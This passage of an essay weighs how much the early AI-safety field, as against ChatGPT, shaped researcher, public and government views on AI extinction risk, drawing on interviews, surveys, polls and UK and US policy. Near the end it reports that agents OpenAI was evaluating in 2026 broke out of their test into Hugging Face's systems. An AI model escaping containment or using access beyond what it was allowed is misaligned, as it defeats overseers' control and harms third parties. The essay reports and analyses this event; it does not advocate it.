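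In these accounts, none of the researchers credits a book or a person from the early field with changing his mind. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been slow to see a risk that other people had recognized 20 years earlier, but he didn't say that he had learned of it from them. Some of their ideas may still have reached him. In his 2023 talk he worried that an AI would discover that gaining more control helps it achieve almost any other goal. This is instrumental convergence, which Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed years before. Hinton could have picked it up from Bostrom or worked it out for himself, because the idea is simple once someone starts thinking about machines with goals.

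Hinton does not share Yudkowsky's certainty that AI will wipe out humanity. In the 2025 interview, he said that view was extreme, and so was LeCun's confidence that people will always stay in charge. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, an estimate he described as "just gut".

### Bengio and *Human Compatible*

The early field plays a larger part in Bengio's account. In Obsolete's podcast *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he said he had first come across the idea of extinction from AI about a decade earlier. Around then he supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was already very worried about it. Bengio did not pay much attention because he thought the danger was too far away for anyone to do much about it, and that AI would bring many benefits first.

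In 2019, Bengio read *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the dangers of AI, before it came out. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says the book made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument intellectually, but it did not change his belief that AI research was, on balance, good for science and society. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which would make it hard to design safety measures in advance. He went back to trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

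ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, because he had not expected machines to master language so soon. GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design. This challenged his own papers, which had argued that such systems lacked something essential. He had also spent over two years on a new training method that might supply it. If larger models were already narrowing the gap, and his method might close the rest, human-level AI could be near. He now expected it within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

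He told the podcast that the two changes added up, "like, one plus one equals two". Russell's book had begun to convince him that controlling AI was hard, and the GPT models convinced him that the problem might arrive soon. He carried on as before for more than three years after the book, but signed the open letter calling for a pause less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

Bengio would probably have reached the same conclusion without Russell's book, though perhaps some months later. In 2023 he started reading more about AI safety and found that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which he could have learned then even if he had never read the book. But without the early field, he would have found much less to read. The field therefore deserves some credit for making his change of mind quicker and better informed, even though a commercial product prompted it.

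Russell's book can be traced only partly to the early strategists. His interest in the subject predated MIRI, and Bengio ends his essay with nearly the same question that Russell's 1995 textbook had asked: "what if we succeed?" In 2015 The New Yorker described Russell as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters among AI researchers, so FHI probably strengthened a concern he already had. Bayesian Investor's review, *Human Compatible* (2020), says he also had much more of the relevant prestige than any previous author on the subject.

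Another passage in Bengio's essay has a more direct link to FHI. It uses a point from Allan Dafoe, who ran FHI's governance team, that caution means different things for scientists and decision-makers. In 1939 Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume one would happen and take precautions. Bengio wrote this after he had changed his mind, so Dafoe helped him explain his position but may not have helped him reach it.

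Both scientists are describing their motives from memory, which is imperfect evidence. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiment who believed they had ignored the outcomes were wrong. Bengio suspects that he had been "looking the other way" because it is painful to think that one's life's work may do great harm. If so, his stated reasons for ignoring Krueger and setting Russell's argument aside are incomplete.

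Other people's reactions are evidence that does not depend on these memories. LeCun saw the same models and knew the same arguments but did not change his mind, so impressive chatbots were not enough to persuade every expert. Krueger became worried without them. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he learned about deep learning in 2012 from Hinton's online lectures and realized that it might lead to superintelligence within a few decades. He was already worried about extinction when he went to study in Montreal, ten years before ChatGPT.

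Bengio has since become more hopeful. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he was "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals. By then he was working at LawZero on what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without acting in it. His 2023 warning supports the early strategists' view that the danger was serious, but not MIRI's view that disaster is almost certain unless governments stop the research.

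### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped fund, published the statement that compared extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger, by then a professor of machine learning, says he initiated it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the preamble presented the statement as a way to overcome the difficulty people can have in voicing concerns about the most severe risks.

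The organizers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. They then circulated it at the large AI companies, where some employees signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day of publication. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told him that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. Hendrycks kept it to a single sentence so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies could all sign. He thought a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message.

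The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Norvig and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and David Silver, one of the scientists behind AlphaGo, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and experts on pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Neither LeCun nor any of Meta's leaders signed.

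Approaching Hinton early may have mattered a great deal. Suppose 100 researchers are privately worried about AI risk and are asked to sign a public statement. Ten will sign whatever anyone else does, 30 more will sign once they see ten names, and the other 60 will sign once they see 40, so all 100 end up signing. If only nine are willing to go first, the list stops at nine, although the researchers' private opinions are almost the same. An organizer who finds one more respected person to sign at the start can therefore raise the total from nine to 100. A long list of signatures is also poor evidence that many people have recently changed their minds, since the signers may already have been worried.

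The statement is good evidence that prepared organizations helped turn private worry into public agreement, but it shows less than Hendrycks's description suggests, because the most famous signatories had already spoken out. Bengio had signed the pause letter in March. Hinton had given his warning to *The New York Times* on May 1. He told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire from Google at 75 and timed his departure so that he could speak freely that day. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee earlier in May that the technology could "go quite wrong". The center gathered these warnings into one that officials and journalists could easily cite, and gave less famous researchers a safer way to join in.

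Comparing the statement with earlier letters helps separate the organizers' skill from the effect of the new models. The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 letter also attracted leading researchers, but its wording was much vaguer. Eight years later, many prominent researchers signed a statement that used the word "extinction". Both efforts were well organized, so good organizing cannot explain the difference by itself. The March 2023 pause letter also appeared after ChatGPT, but few people at the leading AI companies signed it. They were more willing to sign the statement, which named a danger and asked for no particular policy. The center's choice of wording therefore made a difference, though it committed the signatories to very little.

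Without the center, Krueger could probably have taken his idea to another group, such as the Future of Life Institute. That might have delayed him by a few weeks or months in a year when governments were making decisions quickly. But the most likely substitutes also belonged to the early field or had grown up alongside it. Without any of these groups, he would have had to find contacts, staff and credibility on his own.

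The Los Angeles Times (2023) suggested that the warning might be a marketing ploy, since it implied that the companies' products were immensely powerful. This is a fair reason to discount the chief executives' signatures, but it does not explain why Hinton signed after leaving Google, or why Meta's leaders, who also had AI to promote, did not sign.

### What less famous researchers believed

Surveys are a better guide than signatures to what ordinary researchers think, because respondents do not have to defend their answers in public. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has asked researchers who publish at leading conferences nearly the same questions several times. The table compares the October 2023 round, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with the two rounds before it.

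| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting society to give safety research higher priority | about half | about 70% | about 70% |

The typical researcher's estimate of the danger did not change after ChatGPT, but researchers expected advanced AI much sooner. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts notes that the two rounds were only 14 months apart, but the 2023 round covered six conferences and journals instead of two, so part of the shift may reflect who was asked.

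This is much the same change that Hinton and Bengio describe. The question about extremely bad outcomes has no deadline, so someone who once expected the danger in 2070 and now expects it in 2030 could give the same answer as before. Hinton's answer might well have stayed the same, because he already doubted in 2015 that people could control something smarter than themselves.

The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023, the survey team also used a different question, which was directly about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median among the 1,321 people who answered was again 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). According to the survey team, quoted by IFLScience, 38% of respondents gave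 extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10% when asked how good or bad advanced AI would be, while between 41% and 51% gave a figure that high when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment.

Low response rates could make researchers look more worried than they are. Suppose 30% of the people contacted in 2023 would have given at least a 10% chance of disaster. If 20% of them replied and 13% of everyone else did, the overall response rate would still be about 15%, but the worried group would make up 40% of respondents. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk shows how strong selection can be. Before the event began, its median answer to a slightly differently worded question was in the 40–60% range, though this was more than two years later.

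The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Katja Grace, who leads the survey and ran it again in 2024, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust her methods are because of misunderstandings. None of these biases would easily produce the same median three times if researchers' estimates had jumped in 2023.

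The surveys partly support Hendrycks's claim that many researchers were privately concerned. In the 2022 round, held before ChatGPT, the typical respondent gave extinction or something equally bad a 5% chance. But respondents could give a number when asked without worrying about it. Bengio guessed in the fall of 2023 that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to the question had grown from about 0.1% to perhaps 5%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the respondents' answers hard to reconcile, since he would feel "extreme" concern about anything with a 10% chance of ending humanity. Many respondents had probably never connected their estimates with their own work.

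Researchers' belief in the danger therefore seems to have changed less than their beliefs about when it would arrive and their willingness to talk about it. ChatGPT can explain much of the change in the last two, but it cannot explain why support for safety research rose from about half of respondents to about 70% between 2016 and 2022. The early safety field grew quickly in those years and may have caused some of the increase. GPT-3 and other advances may also have contributed, as may worries about biased algorithms, because the survey question covered research on reducing any risk from AI systems.

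### Why universities kept their distance

Some evidence suggests that the early field made academics slower to take the subject seriously. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, organized a meeting on the future of AI at Asilomar in California. Most of the participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. The panel on long-term consequences hinted that the meeting was a response to a "perception of urgency". The New Yorker attributes that perception largely to transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. Bostrom and several of MIRI's early supporters came from that movement. The researchers decided their attention was better spent on near-term problems.

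Bostrom said in 2015 that AI risk had traditionally been a subject for cranks, and that academics did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". But according to The New Yorker, his book *Superintelligence* had helped polarize the debate, making it harder for researchers to take a middle position.

When Krueger arrived in Montreal, he hoped that the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, but he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He says the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He believes this delayed an important public conversation by years.

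The AI safety field's habits did not help it persuade other researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, who compared academics' attitude toward the community to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Many safety researchers published on LessWrong instead of at academic conferences. When Krueger collected their reasons in 2023, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. He warned that some established academics who looked at LessWrong came away thinking its users were confident beginners. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the community the article criticizes, so the article is unlikely to exaggerate the problem for its funder's benefit.

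Defenders can reply that universities had little to offer at the time. Government agencies had limited interest in funding alignment research, academic publishing was slow, and companies such as DeepMind gave researchers more money and time for it. Oxford housed FHI, but the philosophy faculty eventually stopped it from hiring. A safety researcher in 2012 who refused to work outside universities might not have found a job at all. This defense is weaker after 2016, when Russell founded his center at Berkeley with Open Philanthropy's support. From then on, at least some of the field could have worked within a leading computer science department, and publishing more papers would have been fairly easy.

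Krueger's career suggests that better manners and more papers would have done little to persuade Bengio sooner. Krueger did what the critics recommend, studying machine learning in one of the world's best laboratories and raising his concerns there in person. Bengio liked that somebody was working on safety but still paid little attention because he thought the danger was remote. Less eminent academics may have had more to fear from their colleagues' opinions, so a more respectable field might have won some of them over sooner.

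Universities quickly changed their attitude to AI safety once the technology improved. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in academia, with no shortage of students. Applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The safety community was still insular, and much of its work appeared on LessWrong.

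## Public opinion and government action after ChatGPT

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, a whole population can't describe what changed its mind, so the best evidence about the public comes from questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. There are few such questions, but the answers show that general worry about AI and worry about human extinction rose and fell at different times.

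### Polls before and after ChatGPT

Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. YouGov has asked how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026) and the share who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned.

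| | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Concerned about the end of the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (around December 1) |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 45% (around April 1) |

Pew's surveys cannot separate ChatGPT's effect on the 14-point rise from the effects of other events. Pew conducted its 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the figure had barely moved from the year before. The rise came between then and the next survey, in the summer of 2023. Those months included the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google, the scientists' statement on extinction, and a great deal of news about cheating students and threatened jobs.

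*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) has a baseline that predates ChatGPT. The researchers' nonprofit, the Sentience Institute, surveyed 1,232 Americans in November and December 2021 and a separate sample of 1,169 in the spring of 2023. Only nine of 93 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, including a rise in how threatening people found AI. The rise is probably real, because the researchers corrected for the four or five significant results that 93 comparisons would produce by chance at the usual threshold. The questions on threat cover harm to the respondent, to other Americans and to future generations, but do not mention extinction.

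The Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", a question it had first asked in April 2015. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in late January 2023, two months before the pause letter. The margin of error on that difference is between six and seven points, so an 11-point increase is unlikely to be chance. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 42% to 41%.

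That increase is the best polling evidence that the early strategists deserve credit, because it happened before the campaigns of 2023 and concerned the particular fear they had tried to spread. But the two polls were eight years apart, and Musk's warnings, AlphaGo, many films and the first two months of ChatGPT, which 60% of respondents had heard of by then, may all have contributed. People who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried about extinction than people who had heard little or nothing. This seems to be evidence against news coverage as the cause, but age may have hidden an effect, because young adults had heard the most about AI and were the least worried of any age group.

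YouGov's series begins too late to measure the effect of ChatGPT, but it gives some evidence about the campaigns that followed. The first reading, in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), is from April 3, just after the pause letter, and the next YouGov reading in the table is from November 20. In between, hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction and 28 governments endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park, but American concern did not rise. It might have fallen without those events, as it did by the end of 2024, when MarketingProfs reported the low of 36%. Even so, the efforts of 2023 seem to have influenced officials and experts much more than the American public.

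Concern about extinction then recovered, to 43% in the June survey by YouGov (2025) and 45% in the survey by YouGov (2026). These later surveys each have a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller movements mean little, but the ten-point fall and nine-point rise are too large to dismiss. Pew's overall measure hardly moved during the same period, but concern rose among adults under 30. The share of them who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Their concern is more likely to come from worry about jobs than from anything MIRI wrote.

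British opinion moved in much the same way. YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% shortly after the scientists' statement. No other cause gained in the 15 months between the last two polls. Still, 55% chose nuclear war, and people were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. In a later YouGov survey of several Western countries, only 9–16% chose AI.

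### The letter calling for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. The letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Musk, Bengio, Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no leading company announced a pause.

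The letter owed a good deal to the early field of AI safety. Musk's gift had made its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, a major funder of safety research in 2015. Its first footnote cites *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible*, a paper by Richard Ngo and a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. The letter also owed a good deal to OpenAI, because the threshold it proposed was GPT-4, which had been on sale for about a week. The institute could hardly have gathered the signatories so quickly without its history in the subject, and even with that history it could hardly have gathered them a year earlier.

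The letter's most traceable effect was in Brussels, where a group of members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the European Union's AI Act answered it in April with a letter of their own. They thought parts of the original alarmist, but shared some of its concerns and called for a global summit on AI. Their reply shows that the letter reached lawmakers, but not that it led to the summit Britain held seven months later, since other people were proposing international meetings by then.

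Polls are weak evidence of whether the letter persuaded anyone. In YouGov's April survey, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but YouGov had no figure from before the letter. Many supporters may have agreed with the idea as soon as they heard it.

### How Britain came to have an AI Safety Institute

Britain is the strongest case for crediting the early strategists, because its government took up the risks they cared about sooner and more fully than any other. But the government's first steps had little to do with the strategists. In March 2023 ministers published a "pro-innovation" white paper that proposed no new regulator and mentioned existential risk only in passing. In April they committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, modeled on the one that had secured Covid vaccines. They said it would give Britain its own capability in the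 technology and help businesses and public services adopt it safely. The taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, therefore started largely as industrial policy.

The taskforce's purpose changed within about two months. On May 24 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the official account listed existential threats among the risks discussed. The scientists' statement followed on May 30. Sunak responded that he wanted people to be reassured that "the government is looking very carefully at this", YouGov reported. On June 7 he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and later that month the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April asking companies to slow the race to "God-like AI".

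Sunak gave several reasons for the policy, and only some of them came from the early field. In June he told technology executives that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, an argument about national standing. In a speech on October 26 he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases people could lose control of it completely. He quoted the scientists' statement in support. But he also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this, and that he would not rush to regulate. He justified the new institute by saying that companies should not mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess national security risks.

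The early field's influence is easier to see in how the government carried out the policy. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, who had worked at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments develop their own ability to measure and monitor AI systems. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of DeepMind, who had studied AI governance at Oxford, and colleagues including Christiano and Bengio described how to test models for dangerous abilities. In July Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues published a plan for regulating what they called frontier AI. By September the government had renamed its body the Frontier AI Taskforce.

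The taskforce also recruited from the field. Christiano and Bengio joined its advisory board, and David Krueger was among its first researchers. Its first outside partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals (now METR), a testing group that Christiano's Alignment Research Center had set up. Jade Leung, who had led research in FHI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, later took senior posts at the institute.

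At the Bletchley summit on November 1 and 2, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test their new models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute.

Governments would have done something about AI in 2023 even without the early field, since those that had much less contact with it also acted. China issued rules for generative AI in July 2023 that covered illegal content, training data and the labeling of AI output, but did not require developers to test whether people might lose control of a system. The G7 countries began talks on AI at their meeting in Japan in May, a few days before Sunak saw the three chief executives. Without the early field, Britain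 would probably still have had a well-funded taskforce, because ministers had already paid for one. But it is much less likely that the taskforce would have been testing models for dangerous abilities by November, with staff who had thought about the problem for years.

The early field has to share even this more limited credit. British security agencies had their own reasons to care about weapons and cyberattacks, and might have asked for similar tests. Public demand for preparation was also growing. After the scientists' statement, 64% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016. The early field was also lucky that Sunak was prime minister, because he was personally interested in technology and was looking for a subject on which Britain could lead. He held office for less than two years, so if ChatGPT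 had come out two years earlier or later, the same advisers would have had to persuade a different prime minister.

### Critics also give strategy too much credit

Some of the strongest claims about the early strategists' influence come from people who dislike it. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans for AI, and described the ties between effective altruism and the people and groups around the taskforce. A month later, under a headline about a billionaire-backed network taking over Washington, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics he interviewed worried that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms such as biased algorithms,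 and that strict licensing would protect leading companies with ties to the funder.

Both reporters documented real relationships that voters had an interest in knowing about, but neither story establishes what Sunak or Congress would have done with different advisers. Alexander's list of accomplishments relies on the same kind of evidence, who paid whom, and has the same gap. Open Philanthropy had funded so much of the field that a government looking for experts on extreme risks would have had trouble finding many without a link to its money. The links would therefore look much the same even if the government had changed its mind before it went looking for advisers.

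The results also don't support the claim that a network had taken over Washington. Such a network should have been able to get at least one law passed on the safety of the most advanced models, but Congress passed none in 2023 or 2024. Fellows can influence a lawmaker's questions or the wording of a bill even if no law passes, but showing that they did would require drafts and testimony from the offices concerned, and from offices without a fellow for comparison.

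*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is a more careful study. It describes the field as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share beliefs and standards of evidence, and examines how it sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It argues that members will continue to contribute to the global debate because they are spread across industry, universities and policy organizations. The study is good evidence of how the field trained people and kept them in touch, as Open Philanthropy had intended. It explains how the community could have influenced governments, but it has no comparison that could separate the community's effect on attention to AI risk after 2022 from ChatGPT's.

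Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, come closer to separating the causes. They write that the field's culture and its closeness to major donors "help to explain" its rise within leading AI companies in the 2010s. In their account, the field entered the mainstream through those companies and policy discussions after generative AI had become popular with the public. This sequence is consistent with both strategy and capability progress playing a role, but they don't try to estimate how much each contributed.

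Opponents of AI regulation offer an explanation that is easier to test. They argue that when ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers felt they had to do something and turned to groups funded by effective altruists because hardly anyone else had shown up. If this is right, the field's influence should have shrunk once other people arrived. More than 150 people, including critics of the field, attended the forums that Senator Schumer held from the fall of 2023, and the mood in Washington did become calmer afterward. On this account, the early strategists were important for a short time, mainly because they were early.

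### The verdict in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The early strategy looked successful at the end of 2023, when two governments had announced safety institutes and world leaders were discussing loss of control. ChatGPT and GPT-4 created the opportunity, since there is little sign that ministers would have held a summit that year without them. The early strategy had a large influence on how the British government used that opportunity.

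By February 2025 the same strategy looked much worse. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and made them liable for some disasters. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risk of their uses. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. American concern about extinction was near its lowest point in YouGov's surveys.

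AI improved quickly over those 15 months, so capability progress does not by itself raise the field's standing. An American election, lobbying by technology companies and investors, and governments' hopes for economic growth all worked against the field. Strategy caused some of the setback. SB 1047 was the field's own project, and it gave opponents who had paid little attention in 2023 a reason to organize. The change in Britain was smaller than it looked. Ministers said the renamed institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which had never been the early field's priority, and the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities. In September 2025, Newsom also signed a milder law by the same state senator that requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

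Anyone who thought the 2016 grants were wise in November 2023 but foolish in February 2025 was judging them by the political news, since the grants themselves had not changed.

In the autumn of 2026, AI risk is again central to public debate. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development of frontier models, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. A Politico poll surveyed 2,064 Americans over the following days. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted a pause in development, while 31% did not.

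Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's figure in the spring was much lower, at 45%, but the questions differ, and it is easier to be concerned about something AI could potentially threaten than about something it will cause. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the break-in. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less favorable toward AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. YouGov's measure of extinction concern had also risen most of the way back to its earlier level by the spring. The break-in changed what company leaders were willing to say, but these figures don't show that it changed public opinion.

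METR and Redwood Research, which both grew out of the early AI safety field, investigated the break-in and published their findings. Without their work, the public would have depended more heavily on OpenAI's own account. But the early field had also helped start the companies that now build such agents.

High public concern has not yet produced binding federal rules. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on AI, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The American testing center has fared worse than its British counterpart. In November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (Associated Press, 2026)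 reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The two bodies began within days of each other, so later politics explains more of the difference between them than anything the early strategists did.

Voters' fears about AI have also ranked low among their priorities. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled around the beginning of June thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. AI may have mattered more by the congressional elections in November, which the Democrats won by a wide margin. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason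 for the backlash against the president's party. He works for 80,000 Hours, which has long urged people to work on AI risk, so he has reason to see the result as a mandate for action on AI, but he still doubts that Congress can easily pass a strong law. Sixty votes in the Senate might be within reach, but overriding a veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House.
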